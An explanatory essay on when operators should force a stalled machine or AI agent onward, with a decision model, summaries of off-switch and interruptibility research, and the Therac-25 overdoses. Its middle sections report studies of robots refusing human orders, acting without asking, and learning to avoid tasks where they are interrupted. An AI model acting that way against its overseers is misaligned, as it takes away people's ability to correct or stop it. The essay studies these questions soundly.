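# Forcing a stalled AI agent past a fault: when manual override helps and when it harms

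## Faults, stalls and the kinds of override

A manual override is a control that lets a person set aside what an automated machine would otherwise do. Trains, factory robots and software all have some form of it. Deciding whether to use one is hard when the machine stops mid-job, shows a fault message that the operator cannot interpret, and offers a way to continue anyway. Continuing may finish the job, or it may cause the damage that the stop was meant to prevent. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, face the same difficulty when an agent halts partway and waits for permission to go on.

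Suppose a robot that fetches containers from warehouse shelves halts in an aisle with its gripper half extended. Its screen shows an error number and a "Continue" button. Its camera shows an empty aisle, and a worker has to choose whether to press the button. This example is invented, but real machines present similar choices. Magazino's *UT04*, a training page for the German firm's SOTO warehouse robot, lists an "Internal error" attributed to an unknown software issue. Staff are to follow the on-screen instructions and press "Retry", or else contact support. The screen also shows a problem ID, which helps with later troubleshooting but is of little use to the worker in the aisle.

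The worker here is the *operator*, the person with authority to intervene, whether beside the machine or at a distance. A *fault* is any condition, in the machine or around it, that the machine treats as a reason not to continue. Nothing has to be broken: a person standing in the robot's path counts. A *stall* is a halt partway through an action, with the task unfinished and the machine waiting. (Robot makers sometimes use the word more narrowly. MiR, a Danish manufacturer, keeps "stall error" for a robot that has power but does not move.)

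A stop is *true* if continuing would cause harm and *false* if continuing would have been safe. Which kind it is depends on the situation, not the message. If a colleague is kneeling by the shelf, below the camera's view, the stop is true, even if the software halted over a corrupted file. If a reflective sticker has peeled off the shelf and the robot no longer recognises the compartment, the defect is real, but the stop is false if the container would have slid in anyway. The clear camera picture suggests a false stop, but only for the part of the aisle that the camera covers. SOTO's lower laser scanners are similarly limited, detecting obstacles only at a height of 12 centimetres.

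### Five interventions under one name

People use "override" for at least five acts, which differ in what happens to the machine's own checks and in who supplies the judgement the machine lacks.

Stopping the machine is the opposite of what the worker in the aisle is considering. The emergency button on MiR's transport robots cuts the power to all moving parts, according to MiR's *Types of stop*. The robot's checks then no longer control any motion, and the operator's judgment that motion is dangerous prevails. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes this from a temporary interruption, such as a driver pausing automatic parking while small children walk past. During an interruption the system stays active in the background and can resume at once. A full shutdown may require an awkward restart, and Herrmann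 argues that people therefore avoid the emergency button and let a doubtful process run.

A *retry* runs the same action again with the system's checks still active. SOTO's "Retry" button, for example, acknowledges the error and reattempts the action. The operator judges little more than whether another attempt is harmless, because the sensor readings still determine whether the robot moves. If the fault persists, the robot should stop again. MiR's *Error handling* describes this for hardware faults, where the user either cannot clear the error or sees it return until somebody fixes the fault. Retrying is riskier when the first attempt was partly completed. A laboratory robot that dispenses liquid a second time into a partly filled well can deliver the wrong volume even if every check passes. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, written for a pipetting robot, says the user can abort or retry the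 command after an emergency stop, and warns that stopping during dispensing may impair accuracy.

Answering a machine's question seems a milder form of override. Some machines halt by design because they need an input. Boston Dynamics' *Answering a Mission Question* describes a robot mission that can contain a "Prompt" element, and a separate program that monitors the mission for questions and returns the answers. All the checks stay on, and the operator supplies one missing fact or choice that the designers foresaw, such as which of two shelves to use. A question like "Is the aisle clear?" needs more care. If the robot moves because the operator says yes, the answer has replaced a sensor, and an operator who answers without looking has in effect switched off a check.

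A *bypass* switches off or ignores the check that caused the stop so that work can continue. SEW-Eurodrive's *Muting safe process output data (muting F-PO)* describes an extreme form, an emergency mode for industrial drive equipment that suppresses the fault responses of all the safety sub-functions and can make the system start up immediately. The manufacturer therefore requires users to arrange protection for people and machinery beforehand. Once the mode is on, only those arrangements and the operator's judgement can prevent an accident.

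Other designs replace the missing check with a different protection. When somebody mutes the protective fields of a MiR robot, the laser scanners no longer stop it for people in its way, but a speed monitor switches on. The monitor stops the robot if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second, according to MiR's *Safety functions overview*. An *independent barrier* is a protection that still works after an override because it does not rely on the overridden system. The speed monitor works without the scanners but is still part of the same robot, whereas a fence that kept people out of the aisle would not rely on the robot at all.

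This kind of planned muting is not meant for ending a stall. The standard for light curtains and similar devices, as ABB quotes it, forbids starting to mute once the device has switched its outputs off. A bypass can also remain in place after the stop that prompted it has ended. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant where cars cut in from a motorway access road, and who sometimes don't switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time.

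In a *takeover*, the operator performs the action in place of the automation. A worker can drive SOTO with a handheld controller, by default at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The safety sensors remain active, so the robot still slows for obstacles they detect. The worker can also select "Complete manually" and carry the container to its compartment, without any check by the robot's sensors. Either way, the operator has to use judgement throughout the action, whereas pressing a button requires it only once.

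The "Continue" button in the aisle could be a retry, an answer or a bypass. *Forced continuation* is an override in which the operator makes a stalled system carry on despite the fault it reports. A bypass clearly qualifies. A retry does not qualify if the check can halt the machine again, and an answer qualifies only when it replaces the check.

### What the operator cannot see

*Opacity* is the operator's inability to tell, from what the system shows, why it stopped or what state it is in. An operator about to press "Continue" may also not know what the button will make the machine do. Any one of the three can be hidden while the other two are clear.

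In the first example, the screen reads "internal error" and the worker doesn't know why the agent stopped. The worker can see that the gripper is empty and a hand's width from the container, and knows from the manual that "Continue" repeats the reach from the beginning with all sensors on. Herrmann holds that an operator should know at least whether a sensor failed or the system misinterpreted valid data, and gives the example of a self-parking car that rolls towards the unprotected ground around a tree. This distinction also affects whether "Continue" will work, because a dirty lens will spoil the second attempt too, while a momentary misreading may not recur.

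An operator may know what caused a fault but not what state the robot is in now. Suppose a fallen box blocked the aisle, the screen reported it, and the worker has removed it. "Continue" repeats the last delivery, but the robot's body hides the compartment, and the worker can't tell whether the container had already gone in before the halt. The worker therefore knows which command the button sends but can't predict the outcome, which depends on whether the compartment is full or empty. This problem arises in ordinary use with MiR's robots, because an error stop also cancels the current mission. MiR tells users to make sure afterwards that the robot completes its task, especially if it was carrying a load. The robot's own record may also be wrong. In *How to resolve orange errors*, Magazino asks staff on site not to work on an error while the remote team is dealing with it, since this may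 cause confusion and an incorrect robot status.

A worker who has seen the box fall and can see the gripper stopped halfway with its load may still not know what the "Continue" button will do. It might finish the movement, start it again, or carry on with a sensor ignored. Existing machines differ. A MiR robot drops its mission after an error stop. A robot arm running the driver described in *Robot state helper*, a page in the documentation for the open-source robot software ROS, only pauses its program at a protective or emergency stop. When somebody resumes the program, the arm continues what it was doing, so the page advises stopping and restarting the program when recovering from a fault. The same MiR robot can also behave differently depending on why it stopped. It moves off by itself two seconds after an obstacle leaves its protective field, but after a detected fault it waits for someone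 to press "Restart".

How much stays hidden depends largely on design. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents. They concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends not only on the underlying model but also on how much work the agent does between points of human involvement, which somebody sets at deployment. Public reports record the interaction between person and agent unevenly, so the collection is better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

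### When standing still is the danger

A worker cannot always leave the machine where it is, though this is usually safe for a robot in a warehouse aisle. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the similar case of a robot vacuum cleaner, which reaches a safe state by switching off. But a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals.

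An aeroplane in flight has no such state within reach. Its wings need forward speed to hold it up, and the nearest runway where it can stop may be many minutes away. If a fault stops the autopilot in the air, somebody has to take over at once.

Regulations for automated vehicles require a car that can no longer drive itself to bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, normally a standstill. The car could still stop somewhere dangerous, such as across a railway line. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this condition is only the least risky state available in the situation and not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise distinguishes it from a "safe state", since the remaining risk may exceed the accepted threshold. According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator therefore has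 to compare the risk of staying with the risk of rejoining traffic or limping to another position. They also find that the rules describe in some detail how a vehicle should come to a standstill but leave largely open how it should start moving again.

A case similar to the railway one happened in Phoenix on 7 January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi stopped on light-rail tracks as a train approached, according to the AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems*. The passenger got out, and the car then drove along the tracks near another train, according to WMMO's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*. Staying on the tracks was unsafe, and continuing along them was hardly safer. The car needed to move off the tracks, which a button marked "Continue" does not necessarily make it do. Staying and continuing can both be harmful, so the risk of each has to be judged separately.

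Stopping can also do damage. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that an unwarranted press of an escalator's stop button can injure riders, and that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut such a plant down in ordered steps. Similarly, a software agent that halts after deleting old records but before writing the new ones leaves the database in a worse state than before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly defines the interruptibility of AI agents as operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and also reverse an agent's actions.

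### Two ways to be wrong

An operator facing a stall can err by forcing the machine to continue when the stop is warranted, or by keeping it stopped when it isn't. The first error causes the harm that the check was meant to prevent. The second usually wastes time, though at a railway crossing it can kill people. Some designs make the second error less damaging. For example, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes pairing every means of interrupting AI agents with a safe procedure for resuming when the interruption proves unwarranted. Independent barriers limit the damage when someone wrongly forces a machine to continue.

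The two errors also make each other more likely. Herrmann remarks that new systems for predicting machine breakdowns often give false alarms. Each time an operator forces a false stop without consequence, the next stop looks harmless too. *Habituation* is this weakening of a person's response to a warning that has often proved harmless, and it is dangerous because it carries over to true stops.

A design cannot avoid both errors if the worker cannot tell true stops from false ones. Suppose such a worker presses "Continue" in a share *p* of all stalls. The worker then forces a share *p* of the true stops and holds on a share 1 − *p* of the false ones, so the two error rates always add up to one. Magazino puts SOTO's advanced recovery tools behind a PIN. A similar lock on the "Continue" button would lower *p*, and a large green button would raise it, but neither would change the sum. The sum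 falls only if the worker can see something that differs between a true stop and a false one.

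## A decision model for forcing a stopped machine onward

Whether the worker in the aisle should press "Continue" depends on how likely the stop is to be true and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the stop is true, and no longer for how often the worker presses the button. Let *L* be the loss from forcing the robot on in a true stop, and *W* the cost of holding, such as the delay and the call to support. Holding costs *W* in either kind of stop. Forcing costs nothing in a false stop and *L* in a true one, so its average cost is *pL*. The worker should therefore force the robot on only when

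*pL* < *W*, which is the same as *L* < *W*/*p*.

For a car stopped on a railway line, *W* includes the risk of a collision and may exceed *L*. In the aisle, *W* is small, and the ratio of *L* to *W* decides most cases.

### How often a stop is true

In a hypothetical example, 1 in every 1,000 of the robot's actions is dangerous, and its check halts 99% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the check halts 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. So 99 of the 2,097 stops are for real danger, which makes *p* about 4.7%, and forcing the robot onward is worthwhile only if *L* is below about 21*W*.

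Although more than 95% of the stops are false, whether the worker should press the button every time depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Pressing is right if the worst outcome is a scuffed container, a loss equal to ten support calls. If *L* is 50*W*, forcing every stop leads to an average loss of 2.4*W* per stop, compared with *W* for holding.

A more selective check makes forcing harder to justify. If the robot halted only 1% of safe actions, *p* would be 9% and the limit on *L* would fall to about 11*W*.

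### What a view of the machine is worth

Suppose the worker now has a camera picture that looks safe in 95% of false stops and 20% of true ones. About 1,898 false stops and 20 true ones will look safe. Among these, *p* is about 1%, and the limit on *L* rises to about 97*W*. Among the stops that look unsafe, *p* is 44%, and forcing is worthwhile only if *L* is below 2.3*W*.

With *L* at 50*W*, a worker without the picture should hold at every stop, losing *W* each time. A worker with the picture can force the 91% of stops that look safe. The average loss per stop is then 0.47*W* from accidents plus 0.09*W* from holding at the other stops, or 0.56*W* in total. The picture therefore saves about 0.44*W* per stop, while a perfect view would save 0.95*W*.

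If the picture looks safe equally often in true and false stops, the probability stays at 4.7% whatever the worker sees, so the picture cannot change the decision and has no value. This is what opacity means in the model. A sharp image of the wrong part of the aisle can cause it, as can a blank screen.

An informative picture can be worthless if *L* is far from the balance point. The worker should force even the stops that look unsafe when *L* is below 2.3*W*, and hold even at those that look safe when *L* is above 97*W*. The picture is worth most, about 0.71*W*, when *L* is near 21*W* and the decision would otherwise be close. If somebody's hand is at risk and *L* is 1,000*W*, a picture could justify forcing only if fewer than 2% of true stops looked safe.

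These values assume that the worker knows how reliable the picture is. Suppose the camera has frozen, so that 95% of true stops look safe too, but the worker still trusts it. If *L* is 50*W*, the average loss rises to about 2.3*W* per stop, more than twice the loss from holding every time. A real example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine in which the fault itself made the display misleading.

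### What repeated stops mean

After a retry the check may halt the robot again, and whether it does is evidence about whether the stop is true. A retry is assumed to do no damage as long as the check halts it. If the check halts each retry in 30% of false stops and 95% of true ones, one repeated stop leaves 94 true stops and 599 false ones, so *p* rises to about 14%. A second repeat leaves 89 true stops and 180 false ones, so *p* rises to 33%, seven times its value at the first stop, even though the message on the screen is the same.

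| What the worker knows | Probability that the stop is true | Force only if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has stopped | 4.7% | 21*W* |
| It has stopped and the picture looks safe | 1.0% | 97*W* |
| It has stopped and the picture looks unsafe | 44% | 2.3*W* |
| It stopped again on one retry | 14% | 7.4*W* |
| It stopped again on two retries | 33% | 3.0*W* |
| It stopped again on two retries and the picture looks safe | 9.5% | 11*W* |

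Retrying is often better than forcing or holding, but only up to a point. With *L* at 50*W* and no picture, a worker who retries once and then holds loses about 0.45*W* per stall. Two retries reduce this to 0.36*W*, but a third raises it to 0.40*W*. Each retry lets 5% of the remaining true stops past the check, and the robot then completes the harmful action. By the third retry, too few false stops remain for the time saved to outweigh that harm.

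The calculation assumes that the retries are independent, so that for a given kind of stop, each has the same chance of halting again whatever the earlier ones did. Real faults often break this assumption. Suppose a dirty lens causes all of the 30% of false stops that recur, and halts the robot on every retry. Suppose also that any true stop that recurs does so on every retry. The first repeat still raises *p* to 14%, because it rules out momentary misreadings, but *p* stays at 14% even after ten more repeats. The last row of the table also assumes that the picture and the retries do not fail for the same reason, but they may well do so if the check uses the same camera.

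The advice also fails when the retry itself does harm. If the gripper is pressing on a colleague's arm, another attempt injures the colleague before the check can halt it. With *L* at 50*W*, a first retry is better than holding only if it leads to harm in fewer than about 28% of true stops, including those the check misses. A retry can also turn a false stop into a true one, for example by pushing a half-inserted container askew. The probabilities in the table then no longer apply, because they assume that retries don't change the situation.

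### When the machine should leave the decision to a person

So far the machine has only stopped and waited, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can choose whether to wait. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows the action's value, *U*. The robot has a probability distribution over *U*, and switching off has a value of zero.

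They prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The advantage over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting instead of acting at once. In the warehouse example with *L* at 50*W*, continuing rather than holding gains *W* in a false stop and loses 49*W* in a true one. The two terms are therefore 0.95*W* and 2.3*W*, so Δ is 0.95*W*. This equals the value of a perfect view, because the robot learns from the person's answer whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their theorem parallels the one that information never has negative expected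 value.

People make mistakes, and the second part of the analysis allows for them. The person approves the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choice responds strongly to the value of the action. The second is what overruling would cost if it were random. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school is the paper's example of a machine that should not offer an off switch, because the right action is fairly clear and the passenger's judgement is poor.

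Putting the warehouse numbers into the approval formula gives a less extreme case. If β is 10*W*, asking the worker is worth 0.48*W* more than staying switched off. If β is 50*W*, the worker approves so many harmful actions that asking is worth 0.15*W* less than staying off. So a prompt with a "Continue" button can be worse than no prompt, depending on who answers it.

These results are mathematical, and the plots are computed from the formulas. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends them to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. But the game is played once, with no penalty for asking, and the original version assumes the person knows exactly what the action is worth, which a worker looking at "Internal error" does not.

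### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the system, at a loss of 5, while running 1.0 code on version 2.0 fails, at a loss of 1. Not running the code is worth 0.

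If the assistant always asks first, the best the user can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is new. So it can be best for a machine to go ahead without consulting the user, even if the user is perfectly rational.

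That result depends on the machine knowing something relevant that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking loses nothing if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, or if the machine can send the person everything it has observed. For a stalled robot, this is a reason to show the person what the check measured instead of an error number. Giving the person better but still incomplete information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the best machine policy ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, while the assistant stopped asking about one of the two types of code.

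The guarantee also requires the person to treat the machine's halt as evidence. Garber and colleagues prove that more information can make the outcome worse for someone who ignores this evidence. The warehouse robot has a fixed check and, unlike their assistant, cannot adjust to the worker, but the worker can make the same mistake. Let *L* be 2,000*W*, and suppose a worker ignores the halt and starts from the general danger rate of 1 in 1,000. Without a camera, the worker still holds, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 2,000*W* outweighs *W*. If the picture is as reliable in ordinary operation as it is during stops, a safe view lowers the worker's estimate to about 1 in 4,700, and the worker presses the button. The probability of danger given both the halt and the picture is actually 1%, so each such press leads to an average loss of about 21*W*.

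All these results are proofs about a single decision in which the person and the machine share a goal and asking the person carries no penalty. I expect the last assumption to fail most often, because people who answer many prompts have limited attention.

### When the machine should refuse an order

A designer could also let the robot refuse the worker's order to continue. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders so far and takes the action that best fits the estimate. They prove that, with a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never gives a wrong order.

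The case for refusal weakens when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person, a robot whose model lacked some of those features could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot still did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model. A warehouse robot that cannot represent a peeled sticker is missing a relevant feature, so it might wrongly treat a sensible order to continue as a mistake.

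Milli and colleagues also tested a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records how often its own estimate, formed from a single order, would have led to the same action. With a good model, the estimate and the orders should nearly always agree. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when the model was complete.

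The person in this model sees the same situation as the robot and errs only in choosing what to do. A worker who cannot see below the camera's frame makes errors from missing information, which more careful choosing would not fix. The simulated advantage of obedience therefore doesn't carry over to a worker who knows less about the aisle than the robot does.

### What a learning machine takes from an override

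An override can also affect later behaviour if the machine learns while it works. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is caught in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the job, carrying a box is worth only about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so it learns to stay inside and avoid the more important task, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

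Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and keep it from biasing what the robot learns. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimates as though the robot will take the best-known action next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person imposed it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, that Sarsa in general does not, and that a small change to Sarsa corrects this.

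Their definition covers any behaviour an operator imposes, including forced continuation as well as shutdown. If workers force a robot using ordinary Sarsa through every stop, it could learn that halting only delays the delivery slightly, and it would have little reason to halt less often.

The paper reports no experiments, and its proofs assume a finite environment that the robot explores forever. They also assume that pressing the button sometimes has no effect, though the chance of this shrinks towards zero over time. Few people would accept an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning the value of each action. The result is also irrelevant to a robot whose software stays fixed while it works.

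### When control can change hands repeatedly

Besides forcing or holding, the worker may be able to take over the task. In the warehouse example with *L* at 50*W*, suppose that delivering the container by hand costs 0.4*W*. Taking over is then better than holding as long as the worker would cause the harm in fewer than about a quarter of true stops. Two models from 2026 combine the decision to take over with the decision of when to hand control back.

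Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, assume that the person and the automation share one goal and that only one of them has control at any moment. Switching costs *h* for the person, in attention for example, and *a* for the automation. An attempted takeover that the automation has not requested succeeds only with probability *q*. (They call this *p*, but it has nothing to do with whether a stop is true.) Let *D* be the amount by which human control would lower future costs. An attempt always costs *h* but brings a benefit of only *qD* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is at least *h*/*q*. If *D* is greater than *a*/(1 − *q*), it is better for the automation to join in and make the handover certain, at the extra cost *a*. A one-sided takeover can therefore be the best choice only if

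*q* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*).

If the two switching costs are equal, the person must be at least 50% likely to follow through. When *q* is below the threshold, a designer should not count on the person to step in, but could alert them or make switching easier.

Banik and Hovakimyan prove this threshold in full but only outline the proof of their complete switching rule, and the rule as printed seems to contain an error. When *h* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.4, leaving the automation in charge costs 0.4 more than human control would, while an agreed handover costs 0.5. Not switching therefore has the lower cost, but the printed rule selects the handover.

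The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude, with a second control program standing in for the human pilot. They chose the values of *q* by hand. The method's average cost was 40.5, which was 6% lower than under constant control by the simulated human (43.2) and 11% lower than under constant automation (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, but its table contradicts those figures. A rule that called in the simulated human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worse than never switching, with an average cost of 55.3.

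The other model covers errors that cluster. The warehouse calculation gave every action the same 1-in-1,000 chance of danger, but a software agent that has misread a file may go on to edit the wrong one. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents and the effect fades with time. In the model, a supervisor chooses how closely to check the agent's work and how readily to take control or give it back.

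The researchers first looked for clustering of errors in records of real agents. In 78 coding-agent sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents, a model that used the history of errors predicted new ones better than a model that ignored it. The same was true in a second set of 950 agent runs on multi-step tasks. This is early evidence, because the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and the error labels as provisional.

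In the warehouse example, clustering changes *p* before the worker looks at the screen. If a recent incident has raised the danger rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the same stop has about a 20% chance of being true, and the limit on *L* falls from 21*W* to 5*W*. After a long quiet period, the limit would rise again.

The results on supervision come from simulations in which Yan and colleagues trained a switching policy with a standard learning algorithm and scored it on project quality, risk and cost combined. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for constant human control. In runs that began with the AI in control, the human's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 73.6% as the strength of clustering went from half to one and a half times its normal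 value. The human's cost had about as large an effect, since raising its fixed part from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal cut that share from 76.0% to 13.7%. The paper's theorems bound the errors from simplifying the problem but do not guarantee that the trained policy is good.

The simulation assumes that checking slows the spread of errors and that the supervisor sees each incident as soon as it occurs. The supervisor can influence how soon a switch is likely to happen but cannot force one at a chosen moment. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergency overrides, so their model is better suited to deciding how long to supervise an agent after an error than to deciding what to do about a robot that has just stopped beside someone's arm.

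## Accident investigations: operators who forced a machine on, and operators who could not

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In at least three of these accidents, the machine stopped partway through a treatment and the operator, who could not tell why, pressed a key to continue. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They had little direct information about how the manufacturer developed the software, so they inferred most of it from letters and other documents.

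Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, and clinics installed eleven of them. When the machine detected a fault, it could stop in two ways. A *treatment suspend* required the operator to reset the whole machine. A *treatment pause*, meant for less serious faults, kept the settings in place and let the operator resume by pressing one key, "P" for "proceed". The key worked up to five times before the machine suspended treatment automatically.

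Pressing "P" on the Therac-25 was a retry, because the machine's checks stayed on. But the machine measured radiation that was already reaching the patient, so a press could injure someone before the next stop.

Operators could learn little from the error messages. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the operator's manual did not mention these codes and that the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. Stops were also common. One operator involved in an overdose testified that the machine often halted for a low dose rate or for other reasons she could no longer remember, and that she had become insensitive to its malfunctions. She had understood from her training that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate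 malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses.

A clinic could hardly have held at every such stop, since investigating 40 of them for ten minutes each would have taken almost seven hours. But the frequency of the stops did not justify pressing "P". Even if only one stop in 5,000 was genuine, the force-or-hold rule would favour pressing on only if the possible harm was less bad than 5,000 ten-minute delays, or about 35 days of waiting. A fatal overdose is far worse. The operators needed a way to tell the dangerous stops from the rest, which the machine did not provide.

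### Five readings of "no dose"

On 26 July 1985, a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment on the Therac-25. The machine shut down after five seconds with the message "H-tilt". The display read "no dose" and showed a treatment pause, so the operator pressed "P", which was standard practice. The machine shut down again on this attempt and three more, showing "no dose" each time, and then suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

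The woman had felt a burning sensation in her hip. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but according to the autopsy, she would otherwise have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

In the warehouse calculation, a repeated stop was a reason for more caution. The Hamilton operator had readings that seemed to outweigh that reason. They indicated that no radiation had reached the patient, and if that was right, another attempt could do no harm, however often the machine stopped. But all five readings came from the same measuring system, so the fifth added almost no evidence beyond the first.

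AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a faulty switch that sensed the position of a turntable inside the machine, redesigned that part, and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner consider a software error the more probable cause, because one caused a later accident with similar symptoms.

Canadian regulators asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction suspend the treatment, which would have stopped operators from continuing with the "P" key. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. A retry limit is useful when failed attempts have no effect, but on this machine a patient could receive an overdose on the first attempt and another on each retry. The regulators and a consultant hired by the clinic also recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one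 then.

### Six units out of 202

The accidents at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler are the best understood, largely because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated them. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine paused the treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54".

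A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL technician later testified that the phrase meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display indicated a low dose, showing 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P", and the machine stopped again with the same message and the same low reading.

The patient was in a shielded room, and the operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. After the first attempt at treatment, he felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to fetch help when the operator tried again and the beam hit his arm. He then pounded on the door until the operator let him out. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about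 a centimetre across. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the hospital went on using the machine for the rest of the day. The man died of complications five months later.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator treated a man with skin cancer on his face. She made the same correction and got the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran into the room. The patient died three weeks later.

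The operator, the code and the machine were the same in both accidents. In the second, she had another source of information, a sound from the room, which led her to stop treating the patient. Her experience three weeks earlier may also have made her more alert.

The first exposure had already given the second man a fatal dose before the machine stopped, so holding did not save him. Pressing "P" made such injuries worse but did not originally cause them. The added harm is clearest in the last accident, at Yakima in Washington State on 17 January 1987. The operator turned on the beam and then pressed "P", and the patient, who was due to receive 86 rads, felt burning. AECL's preliminary measurements put each exposure at 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the retry would have roughly doubled the overdose.

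### Why the sensors read low

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak electron beam to a safe concentration. X-ray treatment needed a beam with roughly 100 times the current. That beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the output. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each treatment.

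In the Tyler accidents, one part of the program moved the turntable according to the corrected entry, "e". Another part had already read "x" and begun setting up the beam for X-rays. This second part took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets and checked for changes only at the start. An operator who made the correction within those eight seconds got the turntable position for electrons with beam settings for X-rays. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered.

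The dose sensors were ion chambers, which measure radiation by the electric charge it sets free in a gas. The concentrated beam exceeded the most they could register, or saturated them, and they indicated a low dose. An operator who sees a low dose naturally concludes that the patient needs more, so the reading encouraged operators to give more radiation to a patient who had already been overdosed. Hager was looking for an overdose, but his first measurement was still only about 804 rads because his chamber was saturated too. After realising this, he established that the dose was above 4,000 rads.

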